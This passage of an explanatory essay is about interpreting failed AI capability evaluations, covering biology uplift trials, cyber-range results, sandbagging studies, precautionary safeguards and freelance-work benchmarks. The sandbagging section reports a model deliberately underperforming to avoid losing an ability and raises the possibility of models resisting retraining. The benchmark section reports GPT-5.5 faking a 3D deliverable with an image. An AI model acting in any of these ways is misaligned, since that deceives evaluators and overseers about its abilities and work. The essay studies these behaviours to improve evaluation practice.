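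To use more of this information, they fitted a statistical model to all the tasks at once and estimated that access to a language model multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which means the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the statistical model is right.

This makes a threefold improvement unlikely for novices like these with the models they had. A twofold improvement is well inside the interval, and so are no improvement and a small loss. The estimated chance that the models helped was 85.5%, but this analysis is weaker evidence than the main outcome in one respect, because Hong and colleagues chose it after seeing how few people had succeeded.

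The interval also applies to a particular group of people, who had four hours of training in using language models. Of those with access to the models, 40% never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. OpenAI found a larger gain for experts, which suggests that a trained biologist might get much more out of the same model. The participants also did separate tasks in a laboratory that somebody else had equipped, so the trial could not show whether a novice could carry out a whole project.

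Most importantly, the study tested models from mid-2025 and added two newer ones only in its last few weeks. Those models were already old when the results appeared in February 2026. Hong and colleagues warned against using their estimate to measure the worst that leading models could do.

Researchers disagree about how much protection practical skill provides. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), also published by RAND, Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge, the kind people learn by doing rather than reading, and may create a false sense of security. The trial partly supports both sides. Most novices failed at the harder tasks even with a language model, but far more people than expected managed to grow cells without one, although experts had thought this skill would depend on tacit knowledge.

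More recent work has tested AI agents instead of people. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that agents could take the first steps in using specialised biological software, which could reduce the expertise a person needs. The paper recommended further tests of whether agents can design anything with the software.

### How quickly can a failure go out of date?

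The clearest measurements of change come from computer security. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A complete attack on it takes 32 steps, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's new model was the first to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was only about two months older, but it averaged 16 steps and never finished. AISI reported that by May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

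Even before April, "no model can complete the attack" would have been a weak basis for an inability argument. Ten failures out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%. The average number of steps completed was more informative, because Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway through the attack, which left little margin. Mythos Preview was also still improving at the largest computing budget that AISI tried, so a test with a smaller budget would have understated what it could do.

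A second simulation, "Cooling Tower", involves equipment that runs industrial plants. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but the model had got stuck in the ordinary office computing part of the network, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. A month later, the newer version completed the simulation in three of ten attempts. The assumption that a model won't improve after its test can therefore prove wrong within weeks, even if the model's name stays the same.

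These results don't show that the models can break into well-defended companies, because the simulated networks had no defenders, the models started with access, and they weren't penalized for setting off alarms.

### Failing on purpose

A model might also do badly on a test it could pass, which researchers call sandbagging. In the simplest case, the model refuses a dangerous request because its developers trained it to, not as a strategy, and the refusal looks like a failure in the test results. A developer who wants to avoid regulation could also train a model to hide an ability. The more worrying possibility is that a model recognises a test and underperforms because a high score would lead people to restrict or retrain it.

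There is some experimental evidence that models can fail tests deliberately, though only in artificial settings. In December 2024 the evaluation company Apollo Research gave models multiplication problems along with documents saying that models that scored too well would have their arithmetic ability removed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got many more answers wrong than it did without the warning. Nobody had asked it to do badly, but the researchers had designed the scenario to bring out this behaviour, so the experiment shows that it can happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

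The most promising way to check whether a model lacks the ability is to train it further on correct examples of the task. A model that already has the ability should need very few. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues tested this in 2024 by building models that performed well only when the prompt contained a password and otherwise imitated a weaker model. Training on a few good examples was often enough to restore full performance without the password.

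In 2025, a team at AISI ran a harder test in which one group of researchers secretly trained some models to underperform and another group had to identify them. Further training worked well for bringing out hidden abilities, sometimes with a single correct example. It worked less well for detecting sandbagging, because it also improved some models that had not been trained to underperform. An improvement could therefore mean that the training had revealed a hidden ability or that it had created a new one.

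For an inability argument, that confusion may not matter much. If a few examples make a model dangerous, its developer should worry whether the model was hiding something or learned quickly. Failure after such training is harder to interpret. Clymer and colleagues list several ways it could mislead:

- The model can do the task, but by a different route from the one in the examples.
- There are too few examples, or they are too similar.
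- The training itself goes wrong.
- A sufficiently advanced model resists being changed.

They consider a failed test less informative when it relies on reinforcement learning, which rewards good attempts instead of supplying examples. This method can only strengthen behaviour that already occurs. If a model succeeds once in a million attempts and the testers run 10,000, they have about a 99% chance of seeing no success to reward.

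### Acting on "cannot rule out"

Developers have begun to add safeguards before they have clear evidence of danger. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, including filters for dangerous questions and better security against theft of the model. Anthropic had not established that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. But it said it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had been able to do for earlier models. Two months later OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology, again without definitive evidence that it would help a novice cause severe harm.

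OpenAI then did the same for computer security. In February 2026, as a precaution, it classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High in the model's system card. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the next level up, and paused internal work on Astra where that work did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, it announced that Astra was its first model at the Critical level. In this case the precaution looks justified, though OpenAI was judging its own model by its own rules.

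This policy reverses the usual burden of proof, which can be sensible even when a model is probably harmless. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. If it does, releasing it without safeguards would cause $10 billion of harm on average, and safeguards costing $100 million would prevent half of that. The expected savings are 0.05 × 0.5 × $10 billion = $250 million, so the developer should pay for the safeguards. But if the chance is only 1%, the expected savings are $50 million, which is less than the safeguards cost.

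"Cannot rule out" is true in both cases, so a decision requires at least a rough probability as well. Precautions also have drawbacks, since filters that block dangerous questions block some legitimate ones from biologists too. AISI points out that the abilities an attacker wants can also help people defend their networks. If a company raises the alarm over every new model, people may stop listening.

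### Could any result count against the risk?

If every null result means that a model might be dangerous, the claim of risk becomes untestable. A success shows that the danger is real, while a failure can always be explained by a small study, poor prompts, or a model hiding its ability. Each explanation is sometimes right, as the RAND teams and the password experiments show. But a person who accepts them automatically reasons the same way as someone who blames elicitation whenever a model fails a reasoning test.

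These tests usually lack a threshold for how large an effect would be dangerous. OpenAI said in 2024 that nobody had worked out how much extra access to information would be dangerous, so even a precise measurement could not have settled whether GPT-4 was safe in this respect. If a developer had decided in advance that tripling novices' chance of success on a typical task would be unacceptable, the estimate from Hong and colleagues would be fairly reassuring about the models of mid-2025. It would be inconclusive if the limit had been a doubling.

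Developers can still reach negative conclusions. In June 2026 Anthropic said Claude Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help attackers who already had substantial resources. But it judged that the model had not crossed its separate threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Outsiders may disagree, but because Anthropic named a threshold, they can at least say what evidence would change the judgement.

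Some thresholds would be very expensive to test. A trial like the one in 2025 would need about 350 people in each group, instead of about 75, to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the internet group's 6.6% success rate. Participants would spend eight weeks on it, and developers would probably have released newer models before anyone analysed the results.

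## How should an early result be reported and read?

Other people can make good use of an early failure if they can tell what failed, how hard the researchers tried and what else might explain the result. Six pieces of information cover most of this:

1. The claim level: this system on this test, this method, present technology, or any technology.
2. The exact version of the model and the date of the test.
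3. The elicitation, with its budget, and how people did under the same conditions.
4. The rival explanations, and which of them the researchers tested by changing something.
5. An interval around the result, and not just "no effect".
6. A result that would change the conclusion.

The first two items build on Bowman's advice to state what kind of model failed. Readers can check a report against the same list, and if an item is missing, they should usually conclude only that this system did badly on this test.

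### Six items in practice

*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026), a study of how language models use tools, is a good example of careful wording. It tested whether four small open models can tell what a request calls for, such as looking something up or changing a booking. A simple probe trained on the models' internal activity classified at least 92.5% of the requests correctly in all three respects that mattered. When asked directly, the models got between 54% and 69% right. But the probe had learned from 1,600 labelled requests, while each model saw only four examples. Choo and colleagues therefore wrote that the gap "does not show that the models could never express the same labels" with other prompts or training. That sentence would be even more useful in the abstract, which describes the information only as "not reliably expressed".

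Including the date of a result is easy and prevents a lot of confusion. The best AI agent on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance work, scored 2.5% in October 2025 and about 16% in July 2026. An undated description in Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts current scores "in the low single-digit percentages", which was true of every agent in 2025 but is no longer true of the best one.

Elicitation is harder to report because nobody agrees on how much is enough. In its 2024 guidelines, METR asks testers to separate real failures from spurious ones, such as refusals or trouble with a tool, which a modest amount of extra work would probably fix. This separation is sensible when the ability is dangerous, but someone deciding whether to buy a product may want to count the spurious failures too. Either way, the report should state the budget. For example, the UK AI Security Institute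 found that Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at the largest budget tried, which is more informative than the score alone.

Human baselines are expensive, and many are poor. In 2025 Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 of them and argued that the methods weren't rigorous enough, or documented well enough, to compare people and AI reliably. Equal conditions can also be hard to define, because a person may need training to understand a task that a model can attempt from a short prompt. Researchers who can't afford a baseline can state in their report that they don't know how people would have done.

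Calculating a confidence interval usually requires only the number of attempts and successes. Evan Miller of Anthropic recommended in 2024 that evaluators report standard errors and adjust them for related questions. Twenty questions about one passage provide less evidence than twenty questions about different passages, because a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong.

Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, handled rival explanations well. They looked for features inside language models that respond specifically to ungrammatical sentences, and then switched those features off. If the features were real detectors, this should have had three effects:

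- Ungrammatical sentences become more probable to the model.
- Grammatical sentences stay about as probable as before.
- The change is larger for ungrammatical sentences than for grammatical ones.

The study covered six models and 13 kinds of grammatical rule, and only one kind of rule in one model, GPT-2, clearly passed all three tests. Because the study states its tests, readers know what a positive result would have looked like. It also lists three possible causes of the negative result, each of which other researchers can test: the scoring might have missed the right features, the tool for separating features might have merged them with others, or the features might be spread over several layers.

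However, Hardy and Padó also wrote that their study's limitations were "not critical" because the main finding was negative. This is backwards, since limitations like theirs matter more to a claim that something is absent than to a claim that somebody has found it. They had tested a limited range of models with one set of tests, so a detector could exist in a model they left out or show up in a test they didn't run.

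### Can AI agents do open-ended research?

Forecasts of very rapid AI progress often assume that AI systems will soon do AI research themselves. In most tests of this ability, an agent tries to improve a score that a computer can check, but a researcher also has to choose hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle a question, and recognise when to start again. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests this less structured work with "shadow evaluations". An agent receives the main question of a good paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade its attempt as if they were reviewing for a conference. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

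Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about whether a language model's personality traits can be measured and adjusted separately by changing its weights. The other was about models that make predictions from tables of data and can lose accuracy without warning when the data change. Its goal was an alarm that goes off when accuracy drops but not when the change is harmless.

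Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of credit for running the model, rented graphics processors and access to the web. It ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a model use a computer and delegate work to copies of itself. The authors gave the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the alarm paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in OpenClaw, extend the deadline by 24 hours and ask for clearer writing. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but the agents dropped those hypotheses after small, weak experiments. The personality agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five.

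The alarm agent then mistook failed tests for proof of impossibility. It rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left before the original deadline, and wrote a paper arguing that no such alarm could exist. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the original paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". A copy of the model had raised the same objection when it reviewed the draft, writing that "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage". The agent kept responding to such reviews by adding caveats.

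### How far the two rejections reach

Kirgis and colleagues blamed poor judgment, a lack of creative problem-solving, failure to abandon bad approaches, poor use of time and money, and instructions that the agents gradually stopped following. They identified these by reading the agents' logs, so they are descriptions of how the agents failed more than established causes. Some of the team preferred other explanations, such as an early commitment that the agents could not undo. They did change several things that might have mattered, though:

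| Possible explanation | What changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Too little reasoning | Pilot runs had no reasoning and the main runs had a lot | Better papers with the same main weaknesses |
| Too little time | The agents got 24 more hours | They finished with more than half their model credit unspent |
| No instruction to explore | The prompt asked for a minimum period of exploration | The agents still settled too early |
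| The model or its software | GPT-5.6 Sol tried the alarm question in OpenAI's Codex | Similar failures, but a better choice of data |
| Biased graders | Nothing | Unknown |
| No option to hand in nothing | Nothing | Unknown |

The check with GPT-5.6 Sol makes it less likely that a fault in OpenClaw explains everything, but it was only one run on one question, with no reported score from the original author. Opus left most of its credit unspent, while GPT-5.6 Sol went through its $3,000 in just over two days, leaving almost nothing for writing the paper.

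The biggest gap is that nobody gave a human researcher the same question, six days and the same budget. The original authors had spent months on their papers and used far more computing power, and the conference had not yet accepted either paper when Kirgis and colleagues published. Acceptance is also a noisy standard. According to experiments by NeurIPS, about half the papers it accepts would be rejected if it ran the process again. The AI's papers scored 1 and 2 out of 6, so a second review probably wouldn't have led to acceptance, but those scores don't show how much better a person would have done in a week.

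The sample is also tiny. Two rejections out of two are compatible with a success rate of up to about 78%, by the same calculation as for the thirty cows, so they can't rule out an agent that usually succeeds. The low scores and the reviewers' comments make such a high rate implausible, but both depend on judgement.

Before the experiment, the median estimate among twelve collaborators was a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance, so the rejections were not much of a surprise. The engineering was surprising, because nine of the eleven people who answered a question about it had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

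Kirgis and colleagues make a broader claim in their paper's introduction than in its abstract. In the abstract, they conclude that today's agents "struggle with critical parts of the research lifecycle", which fairly describes the agents they tested. In the introduction, they claim early evidence that today's leading models "cannot solve weeks-long, open-ended AI research questions". That covers models they had not tested, including Claude Fable 5, whose AI research abilities Anthropic had deliberately limited.

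The evidence supports the conclusion that in mid-2026 Claude Opus 4.8, using general-purpose software, could do nearly all the engineering for two AI research projects but did not produce an acceptable paper on either in six days. GPT-5.6 Sol had similar trouble with one of the projects. These results are some evidence that other agents of the time would have struggled too. They are weak evidence about how soon AI will speed up AI research, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, because much of that research might consist of improving measurable scores.

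The team disclosed that some of its core members were known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and that one of them had co-written the alarm paper. They released the reviews and whatever logs they could without exposing an unpublished paper, and planned further tests with Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. If the original authors accepted papers from those models under the same conditions, the conclusion would be out of date.

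### From 2.5% to 15.8% of freelance projects

Later results have already overtaken the first one reported on the Remote Labor Index. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 projects, mostly from freelancers who had done them for clients. They include animations, floor plans, jewellery designs and data charts, and half of the projects took a professional more than 11.5 hours. An AI agent receives the client's instructions and files. Three people compare its work with the professional's, and the majority decides whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

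The best agent in October 2025, Manus, passed 2.5% of tasks. Mazeika and colleagues wrote that most work of this kind "currently remains far beyond" the agents' capabilities. "Currently" is a useful qualifier, but a pass rate can't measure how far short the agents fall. An animation that needs one small fix to be acceptable fails just as an empty file does. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also had people judge which of two agents' work came closer to acceptable, and on that measure newer models were steadily improving even though nearly all their work failed.

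The evaluators also described very different kinds of problems. About 18% of the agents' submissions had corrupted or unusable files, 36% were incomplete and 46% were of poor quality, with some submissions in more than one group. A better tool might be enough to prevent corrupted files, but fixing a problem like childish drawing probably requires a better model.

Popular accounts repeated the number but left out most of this context. *Beyond the Hype*, an article from the United Nations University, said that today's agents "fail at 97% of real remote work tasks". That is close to the best agent's failure rate on the benchmark, but the benchmark excludes tutoring, project management and any other work that involves dealing with a client or a team.

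By July 2026 the best score was more than six times as high, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The intervals here are calculated from the number of projects passed, assuming that each score covers all 240:

| Agent | Projects passed | Automation rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus (2025) | 6 | 2.5% | 1.2% to 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 4.2% | 2.3% to 7.5% |
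| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 6.3% | 3.8% to 10.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 | 8.3% | 5.5% to 12.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% | 11.8% to 21.0% |

The rise from Manus to Fable 5 is much too large to be chance, but the order of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 is uncertain. The newsletter Import AI (2026) and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* both gave Fable 5's score as 16.1%. The Decoder's article also explained that this score was based on 218 of the projects and would be 14.6% if the model failed all the others. Reporting the worst case is a simple way to deal with missing results.

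Better models are only part of the explanation for the rise. The Center had also improved the elicitation by allowing up to 24 hours per project and providing more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticises the work until it approves it or the money runs out. It ran each model in the strongest commercial software for that model, whereas Kirgis and colleagues had mainly used software that works with any model. The Center's choice is better for finding out what a model can do, but using the same software makes it easier to compare models. Separating the two causes of the rise would require running a 2025 model in the new set-up, and the Center reported no such test.

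Good scoring also takes a lot of time. At the 11.4 minutes per judgement that Mazeika and colleagues measured, three people need about 137 hours to judge one agent on all 240 projects. The Center tried to replace them with an AI judge, which it adjusted to match human verdicts on older AI models. The AI judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people passed 6.3%. In one case, GPT-5.5 was supposed to build a 3D model of a bathroom but used an image generator to fake a picture of it, which a judge can notice only by opening the 3D model. Automatic scoring can therefore produce false successes as well as the false failures found in coding benchmarks.

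Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a score of 100% would not show that AI can do a whole job. People score 100% by definition, because each professional's own work sets the standard for that project. Mazeika and colleagues did not report how often a second freelancer would have matched the first.

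### When should a funder stop?

A funder may stop supporting research because it thinks the goal is impossible or because it thinks the money would do more good elsewhere. It should state its reason, because outsiders easily mistake the second reason for the first, as they did with ALPAC.

It helps to write the stopping rule before the results arrive. For example, if a method would be useful only if it worked at least 20% of the time, the funder could agree to stop after 14 independent failures in a row. If the true rate were 20%, this would happen only 4.4% of the time (0.8¹⁴), so the funder would rarely abandon a useful method. The failures wouldn't establish that the success rate is zero, but the funder can decide to stop without knowing that.

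A stopping rule can also make a doubtful project worth starting. Take the dairy cooperative again, with a detector worth €2 million that would cost €500,000 to develop, and a 20% chance that it can work. Paying for everything at once is a bad bet, because the expected value is €400,000. But suppose that a €40,000 pilot would succeed 80% of the time if the detector can work and 10% of the time if it can't. The chance that the pilot succeeds is

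0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 24%.

If the pilot succeeds, the chance that the detector can work is 0.16 / 0.24 ≈ 67%, so full development has an expected profit of about €833,000. Multiplying this by the 24% chance of a successful pilot and subtracting the pilot's €40,000 cost leaves roughly €160,000. The plan is worthwhile only if the cooperative stops when the pilot fails. Otherwise it pays for full development whatever the result, and for the pilot as well.

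The funder and the researchers also have to agree on the test in detail, which nobody had done for ARPA's speech targets. Fixed targets may lead researchers to neglect good ideas that don't help with the test. A rule can also end a project because of a faulty test, for example if a noisy milking pump was running beside the microphone. The cooperative could say in advance what would make a test invalid and allow one repeat. If it decides this only after seeing the result, a hopeful engineer will nearly always find something wrong with the test.

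When a project stops, the funder should record what would make it worth reopening. After a failed pilot, the chance that the detector can work is 0.04 / 0.76 ≈ 5%, which still makes the attempt worth about €105,000. If a cheaper method brings the development cost below that, the cooperative should reconsider the project.
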